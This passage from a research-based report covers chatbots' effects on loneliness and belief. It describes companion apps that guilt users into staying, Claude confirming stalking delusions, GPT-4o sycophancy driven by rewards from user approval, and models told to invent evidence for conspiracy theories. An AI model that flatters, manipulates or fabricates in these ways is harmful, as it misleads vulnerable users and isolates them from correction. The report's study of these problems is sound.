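This trial found an effect on contact, while Guingrich and Graziano found none. Apart from group size, the most likely reason is that the two trials changed different things. Ten minutes of prescribed chat with Replika may replace time that people would have spent on their phones anyway. A two-week ban on assistants affects every small question a person might otherwise ask someone else. If so, using assistants for practical help could reduce human contact more than using companions does, even though companions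 get most of the attention.

### A chatbot or a stranger

People may also choose a chatbot when they could have had human company. Researchers at the University of British Columbia compared the two in a study of 296 students in their first semester, when many people know hardly anyone. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

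The researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend, so rudeness is unlikely to explain its poor result. Epley, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks conversations with chatbots don't give people the sense of being known by another person. This fits fairly well with Kirk and colleagues' results, in which people's feeling that the chatbot understood them declined by about 1.7 points a week.

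The stranger has an advantage in countering epistemic isolation that the loneliness scores don't measure. As a fellow student, she attends the same university and has her own opinion of it. She can tell someone who feels picked on by a lecturer that he treats everyone that way. But first-year students are unusually easy to pair up, and the trial provides little evidence about people who are housebound or have just moved to a village where they don't speak the language.

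### What companions do for people

Companions can relieve loneliness for a short time. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people answered questions about loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with either a companion called Jessie, a general AI assistant, or a highly constrained chatbot. The researchers expected the companion to help most, mainly by making people feel heard. Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt slightly better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a distant one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over a month.

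Brief relief is still worth having, particularly for someone with nobody to call at three in the morning. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study of students who used chatbots, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in comparable student populations. It suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The high figure mostly reflects who chooses to use companions, and a student with no other source of comfort has more to lose if someone takes the chatbot away.

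Some users also say that a companion helps them deal with people. Researchers interviewed 18 active users, and Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many practised difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them with, for example, a supervisor at work. This probably helps users find the words more than it helps them predict the answer, since a chatbot that tends to agree may not respond as a supervisor would. Eighteen interviews can show that this happens, but not how often the real conversation follows or how well it goes.

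### Company without checks

The trials measure friends, hours and moods, but rarely record whether anyone questioned a participant's beliefs. Contact with other people is only a rough proxy for this. Brooks was still in touch with his brother and colleagues, but he was guarded with them. On the other hand, a man who phones his sister for a recipe may mention that he has stopped taking his tablets, and she may question that decision.

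Kirk and colleagues did measure one belief, whether AI is really conscious. After a month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 4.9 points higher on these questions than the others. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, and the change was far milder than the beliefs about sentience in the 19 users' logs. But it shows that a friendly manner can shift what people believe about the world as well as how they feel about the chatbot. The researchers didn't measure whether these people had discussed the question with anyone else.

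A future trial could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking participants each week to name one important decision or belief, list everyone and everything they had consulted about it, and say whether any source had disagreed. Researchers could then compare the answers from people with and without a chatbot. A user might see just as many friends as before but no longer tell them about anything he has already settled with the chatbot, and the existing measures would not detect this change.

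### Guilt at goodbye

Time away from a conversation is also an outside check, and some companion apps make it harder to leave. Julian De Freitas's study *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* audited how six major apps reply when a user says goodbye and found manipulative farewells in five, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty or afraid of missing out, and others described physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population.

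A user who says goodbye to a chatbot may be about to sleep, eat or see somebody, and any of these could make an idea from the conversation look weaker. Users also seem to take goodbyes seriously. When Kirk and colleagues' trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

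Some people may have stayed to argue or to be polite, so higher engagement doesn't show that users believed the appeal or enjoyed it. It also doesn't show that the extra minutes came out of time with friends. Still, it is hard to think of a benefit to the user that would justify the practice. Unlike a break reminder, which prompts a pause, a reply like this works against one the user has already chosen.

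### Replies that rank the chatbot above people

A chatbot can also discourage human contact by presenting itself as better than people. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark, *INTIMA*, to test for this and other signs of companionship. They studied 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI and had language models write 368 messages that such users might send. They sent the messages to four models, and a fifth, Qwen-3, rated the replies.

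In one message, the user tells the chatbot that it seems to be the only one who truly understands them. Claude Sonnet 4 replied warmly but encouraged the user to nurture their relationships with people too. Gemma-3 replied that the message "really brightens my day" and offered to keep talking.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, but they rarely encouraged isolation, which Kaffee and colleagues define as explicitly presenting the AI as superior to humans. Encouraging isolation was the least common of the four companionship traits, and when Qwen-3 detected it, the rating was usually low or medium. However, it appeared mostly in replies to the most sensitive messages, about intimate relationships or personal vulnerability.

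The models were also inconsistent about directing users to other people. Claude was the most likely to do so when users described a close relationship with it. But when users disclosed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief, Claude and Gemma were the least likely to set boundaries. The results come from single replies by 2025 models, so they can't show how current products behave after weeks of conversation.

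The definition of isolation is also too narrow to cover all of the danger. The reply that helped Brooks discount his brother's concern didn't describe ChatGPT as better than the brother, so a benchmark that tests only for explicit comparisons between AI and people could easily miss it.

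## One and a half million Claude conversations: how common distortion is and why users like it

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, to estimate how often a chatbot confirms false beliefs in ordinary use. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was partly evaluating its own product. The team did publish its prompts, so other developers can run the same analysis.

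### Potential and actual distortion

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarized groups of similar conversations.

The main measure is reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to a false belief. A conversation is rated severe only if Claude confirms a delusion, such as belief in a government plot, or supplies made-up information. Actual distortion requires some sign that the user adopted the belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of what Claude had confirmed.

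Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and actual distortion in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. Opus also looked for actual distortion in conversations with only moderate potential, so the conversations with actual distortion did not necessarily all have severe potential. The two figures therefore don't show that most conversations with severe potential misled someone.

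In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user, and replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users who thought they had a cosmic mission took each of Claude's endorsements as independent confirmation, although they all came from the same source. These users often cited other chatbots' replies as further evidence.

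The rates are less exact than they look. The published margin for actual distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for sampling error but not for rating errors. Opus came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe ratings are so rare that if Opus wrongly gave one to just one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

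Other errors push the rates down. The first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who act on a false belief don't necessarily come back to tell Claude about it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figure for actual distortion is probably a lower bound. They may be right, but that depends on how many false alarms the figure includes.

### The riskiest subjects and users

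The team also looked for two related problems, in which users hand their moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion or either of these problems, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

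When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about outside checks, since nothing in a chat window can show that a user has misread his ex-girlfriend. The risk usually came from Claude agreeing with the user, and outright invention was rare. Users seldom tested what Claude said, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew as they went on.

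Four conditions, which the researchers call amplifying factors, tended to accompany distortion:

- treating Claude as an authority
- emotional attachment to it
- depending on it to function
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation

Severe vulnerability was the most common of the four, at about one conversation in 300. Both potential and actual distortion generally became more frequent as any of the four became more severe. Authority and attachment were most strongly linked to users actually adopting a distorted belief or acting against their values. However, one model rated all the measures from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could easily have scored high on several at once.

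People can rely heavily on Claude without being totally isolated. About a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy dependence came from people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the rest came from people who had some human support and used Claude to fill the gaps.

### From conversations to people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the round number that Sharma and colleagues use. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distortion.

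Those 76,000 conversations don't necessarily come from 76,000 people. The 19 users in the chat-log study averaged about 250 conversations each, so a fairly small group of heavy users could account for many of the 76,000, day after day. If the risk were instead spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one such conversation that year. The risk is probably concentrated among heavy users, but the researchers didn't link conversations by user, so nobody can calculate the number of people from their data. Even in an ordinary sample, conversations can considerably outnumber users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million randomly selected conversations and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users.

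Rating one transcript at a time also misses slow change. If a man's opinion of his sister sours slightly in each of forty conversations, every one may be rated "mild". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem with ChatGPT's safeguards, in which some warning signs look harmless until someone reads several conversations together. To address this, ChatGPT uses short, temporary notes about earlier conversations when there is a serious safety concern. So far these notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a slowly growing false belief would probably not trigger them.

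Transcripts also don't show whom else a user has asked. In Anthropic's later sample, 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned another source of support, such as a friend, a professional or a website. The other 78% may have had one but seen no reason to mention it.

### How the companies' figures compare

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months before the Claude sample, that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this is about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, and note that nobody outside the company has validated the figure.

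| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
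| Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance conversations with sycophantic replies | 9% |

The similarity between 0.07% and 0.076% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people by their own apparent symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations mainly by what the chatbot replied. OpenAI's figure would include a manic user whom ChatGPT steered towards a doctor, and the other figure could include a conversation in which Claude told a healthy user a made-up fact. Some people have psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot, so ChatGPT certainly did not cause all 560,000 cases. OpenAI also warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of such rare cases.

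OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new percentage. Anthropic's newer figures cover sycophancy, a milder and more common problem. Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of the conversations in its sample, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 0.5% of the whole sample. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. An ordinary user is therefore far more likely to get one-sided advice about a partner than support for a delusion.

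### The rise during 2025

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Actual distortion also rose that summer but fell again by the end of the period.

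The increase came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rates rose over several months, and a release alone should have changed them at once. A shift toward riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude became more likely to distort beliefs.

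### What a thumbs up rewards

Across subjects, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had actually adopted a false belief were also rated above average.

That last result makes sense, because someone who has just accepted a false belief thinks they have learned something. Ratings can reveal a mistake only if the user notices it. By contrast, approval was well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Those users often expressed regret, as when they sent a message Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me".

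The ratings can't show that distortion caused the approval. Only some people rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

Approval also feeds into the training described earlier, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets.

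The share of harmful answers changed little as the preference model had more answers to choose from. The share should have fallen if the model reliably scored harmful answers lower than others, and risen if it scored them higher. The model sometimes chose a harmful answer when a better one was available, so training on its scores would do little to remove the problem. But it didn't favour such answers as strongly as the users' own ratings would suggest. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

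### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o gave users' approval more weight by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impressions and released the update.

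The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

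This is the clearest public example of user approval shaping a product, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. User feedback also helped expose the problem over that weekend. People may enjoy a flattering reply and still object when they see the same flattery everywhere, but an isolated user is less likely to make that comparison.

OpenAI says it now tests for sycophancy before a release and can block a launch over a model's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to train sycophancy out of Claude. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't, so Anthropic wrote practice scenarios in which people argue with Claude or flood it with one-sided detail. It then replayed real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7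 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic admits it can't tell how much of this came from the new training. The improvement may not extend to severe cases either, since in DelusionEval, Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about as often as the older Claude Haiku 4.5. But the result suggests that a developer can make a chatbot less agreeable than it would be if user ratings guided its training.

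### Experiments on sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used experiments to test whether flattery changes what people think of their own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 models sided with the user. Across general requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

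The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. An adviser who tossed a coin would have done the same about 50% of the time. Because the set contained only people whom Reddit users had blamed, any disagreement with their judgment counted as leniency. The comparison on general advice is therefore better evidence of a bias.

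Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to take the participant's side or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

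| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
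| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A single sycophantic conversation made people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise, and it made them want to return. When people in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which made it easier to forget the most obvious outside check in a quarrel.

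In the experiment with varied labels, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than people who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally. The earlier experiment with warning labels had a similar result.

The main weakness is that the comparison group's chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The researchers had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody judged who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether anyone later made peace.

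The same team has repeated the result once. The earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported only two of the experiments, and the one with varied labels then gave similar results. In the main published challenge, the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that sycophantic advice had these effects but raises questions about the methods and what the findings mean. One issue is which humans a chatbot should be compared with. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, defends using strangers with no stake in the dispute, because people often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider. It leaves open whether friends would have sided with the user as often as the models did.

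### Wanting support, or wanting to defer

A thumbs up may mean that the user felt comforted, or was glad not to have to write a difficult email. A friend who takes someone's side after a bad day can comfort them without giving poor advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients, for example, often have good reason to defer to doctors. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic says that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of personal conversations.

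This is a good defence of handing over a decision, but it is much weaker for beliefs about facts. Someone who lets Claude choose the wording of a message may get what she wanted. But if she relies on Claude to tell her whether her neighbours are spying on her, she wants the answer to be right, and she approves of a false answer only because she doesn't know it is false.

A chatbot can also be supportive without agreeing. In the experiment that varied tone, a warm, human-like style did not detectably change how far people accepted the criticism or the praise. It did narrow the flattering adviser's lead in trust over the critical one, although this result was barely statistically significant. If it holds up, developers could give people much of the warmth they reward without telling them that they are right.

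## Debunking dialogues: a one-on-one chatbot that corrects false beliefs

A private conversation with a chatbot can also make someone's beliefs more accurate. The best evidence comes from experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, a hard test because earlier attempts to correct these beliefs usually had small effects.

In January 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand began asking Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The analysis included only people who gave at least 50. The researchers gave the chatbot each person's reasons, so it could address their specific evidence, and instructed it to argue them out of the theory. The conversation had three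 rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the same chatbot about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who discussed their theory with the AI, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. In the experiment with the larger effect, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the belief had returned.

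A professional fact-checker checked a sample of 128 claims the chatbot made and judged 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The chatbot didn't detectably reduce their belief, but there were too few of these participants to be sure.

In 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected archive they released that September has 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20%, lasting two months. Brendan Nyhan, the first author of the Facebook feed experiment, told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags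 paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore seems secure, although some of the exact figures in the original paper are less certain.

### Why the dialogues work

The chatbot might have succeeded because it was polite or seemed neutral, or because it wore people down with long replies. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people.

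| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **GPT-5.2** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
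| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the chatbot relied instead on analogies and on asking people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. The version instructed to inform was much less warm than the standard one but worked about as well. A single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

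The GPT-4 comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half the standard effect, so warmth or apparent neutrality could still help somewhat. But a chatbot doesn't seem to need either to correct false beliefs.

Whether people know they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to matter much. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persisted when people thought the chatbot was human. The 955 participants each had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. A separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". A well-informed person could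 presumably do the same, but hardly anyone knows the evidence against every theory a stranger might bring up.

### Where they work less well

Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the average rating after the standard conversation was 65.9, and only 23% of those who had started above 50 ended below 50. In 2024, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

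Distrust also weakens the effect. The 2024 dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI and public institutions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested two treatments, and people given the stronger one rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) reports that when American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, those who already accepted the scientific consensus found ChatGPT more credible. People with false beliefs may therefore be less inclined to believe a chatbot that corrects them.

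Costello, Pennycook and Rand think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. The participants in the experiments were paid to take surveys and hadn't gone looking for someone to contradict them. The experiments also weren't designed to treat people with delusions, and a conspiracy theory picked up online is probably easier to give up than a delusion.

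### The same chatbot arguing for the conspiracy

If evidence is what persuades people, invented evidence might persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In most versions, the instructions allowed it to make up evidence.

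| Chatbot | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and almost as effectively. Debunking did produce more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The participants started out undecided, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot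 could convince a firm sceptic.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the accuracy instruction. It mostly didn't promote the theory when told to, and people's belief fell by 14 points.

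Accuracy alone doesn't remove the danger, though. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. This fits the mathematical model of a truthful flatterer, a chatbot that misleads people by choosing which true things to mention.

#### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory then had a corrective conversation. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemtrails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. On average, the correction more than reversed the increase in belief. Among people who had talked to the version without safeguards, belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

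An isolated user can't expect such a good correction. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. The correcting chatbot then received the whole transcript, including the hidden instructions to mislead, and rebutted each false claim within minutes. Brooks had none of this help, and he had already told the authorities about his discovery by the time he went back to Gemini.

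In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by at most 8.8 points after promotion, even though three of the four models had substantially raised private belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public. That would limit the spread of false claims, but it would also give fewer people a chance to object to what the person now privately believes.

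### How they differ from delusional spirals

Both kinds of conversation involve one person and one chatbot, but they differ in almost every other way.

| Feature | Debunking dialogue | Delusional spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One message to a few rounds, usually within ten minutes | Often weeks; about 300 hours for Brooks |
| Who sets the goal | Researchers | The user and the chatbot, as they go along |
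| Disagreement | The chatbot has instructions to present counterevidence | The chatbot mostly agrees |
| Subject | Usually a known theory with published evidence against it | Often a new theory or a private suspicion |
| Who measures the belief | Researchers, before and after | Usually nobody |

The goal given to the chatbot seems to matter most. In the 2026 experiments, the same model shifted people's beliefs about equally far in either direction, depending on its instructions, in conversations of similar length.

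Conversation length alone can't explain the difference, since a few minutes were enough both to correct people and to mislead them. But a long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to affirm a false belief. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeatedly asserted a false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it, and some models switched back and forth. At the highest rate, a user who repeated the statement fifty times would get about six affirmations, and one who badly wanted it to be true might remember only those six.

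The chatbot didn't need instructions to persuade people, since it worked as well when instructed to inform them. But even the informing version had instructions to give relevant counterarguments. The experiments didn't test what happens when someone mentions a conspiracy theory to a chatbot without such instructions, which is the kind most people use.

The subject of the conversations also limits how far the results apply. Except when told to avoid evidence, GPT-4 made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation. It could explain, for example, that a rod along the top of the Apollo flag held it out. No published facts like this can settle a user's suspicion about his neighbours. A chatbot can still say that it doesn't know, but that is a much weaker correction than a specific fact.

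Outsiders who measure a person's belief can notice when it is moving in the wrong direction. The researchers recorded each participant's starting belief as one sentence and one number, and they arranged a correction for everyone they had misled. A user in a spiral usually has no such record. He could write down a belief and how sure he is of it before a long conversation, then compare afterwards. This would show him how far his belief had moved, but he would still need another source to judge whether the change was right.

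### A chatbot as an outside check on a closed group

Someone can also be isolated inside a human group, such as a sect or an online forum whose members have learned to distrust everyone else. A chatbot could give a member an outside check on the group's beliefs. He can question it in private without risking his friendships, and it can address his particular reasons for his belief.

Some evidence suggests this could work. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, participants said whether people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. In an experiment with 1,224 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found a reduction in beliefs deeply tied to religious and ethnic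 identity.

But having friends who share a belief is different from belonging to an echo chamber. A group can warn its members about chatbots as it does about newspapers, and the research on perceived political bias suggests that such warnings would have some effect. Derek Black left the neo-Nazi movement after many dinners with someone he came to trust, and eight minutes with a chatbot probably wouldn't often do as much.

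A chatbot can serve as an outside check only if it is independent of the group and will disagree with the user. A group could easily provide a chatbot that isn't independent. Participants in the 2026 experiments couldn't see the chatbot's instructions, and standard GPT-4o followed instructions to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time. Even an ordinary product may pick up some of the group's views from the member's messages and from its stored memory of him. Chatbots also vary in how readily they disagree with users, as the sycophancy rates in ordinary use show.

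The user can't verify either condition during the conversation. People who talked to the promoting version of GPT-4o without safeguards rated it about as unbiased as others rated the debunking version. They also thought its arguments were stronger and that it gave them more new information. Asking the chatbot whether it is independent doesn't help, since a chatbot instructed to mislead can say yes.

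Disagreement is a better sign, but it is easy to misread. A chatbot that contradicts a loyal member about the group's central belief probably isn't working for the group, but one that contradicts a member who has started to doubt may be doing what the group set it up to do.

The evidence has to come from outside the conversation. A user can check a specific claim the chatbot made in a source that neither the group nor the chatbot chose. Researchers can give several products the same instructions and compare the results. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this and found that GPT-5.2 followed instructions to promote a theory in 21% of conversations, while the three other newer models did so in 88% to 97%. Such comparisons go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models.

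A good chatbot could make a great difference to a sect member who otherwise hears only from the sect. If he then leaves the sect and takes every question to the chatbot alone, his beliefs may be more accurate than before, but he will again depend on a single source to catch his mistakes.

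## Timed reminders and breaks in New York and California law

A user who relies on one chatbot hears from other sources only when he stops using it, so an obvious safeguard is to interrupt him. Designers call any feature that slows or interrupts use "friction." In 2025, New York and California passed laws requiring a reminder at least every three hours in some chatbot conversations.

### What the 2025 laws require

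New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, as Article 47 of the state's General Business Law. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires AI companion providers to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while it continues.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows to be minors. Each reminder must say that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break.

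| Requirement | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Not-human notice | All users, at the start and every three hours | Known minors; other users only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Suggestion to take a break | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it, and referral to a crisis service | A published protocol for preventing harmful content, and referral to a crisis service |
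| Reporting | None | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Maximum penalty or minimum damages | Penalty of up to $15,000 a day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

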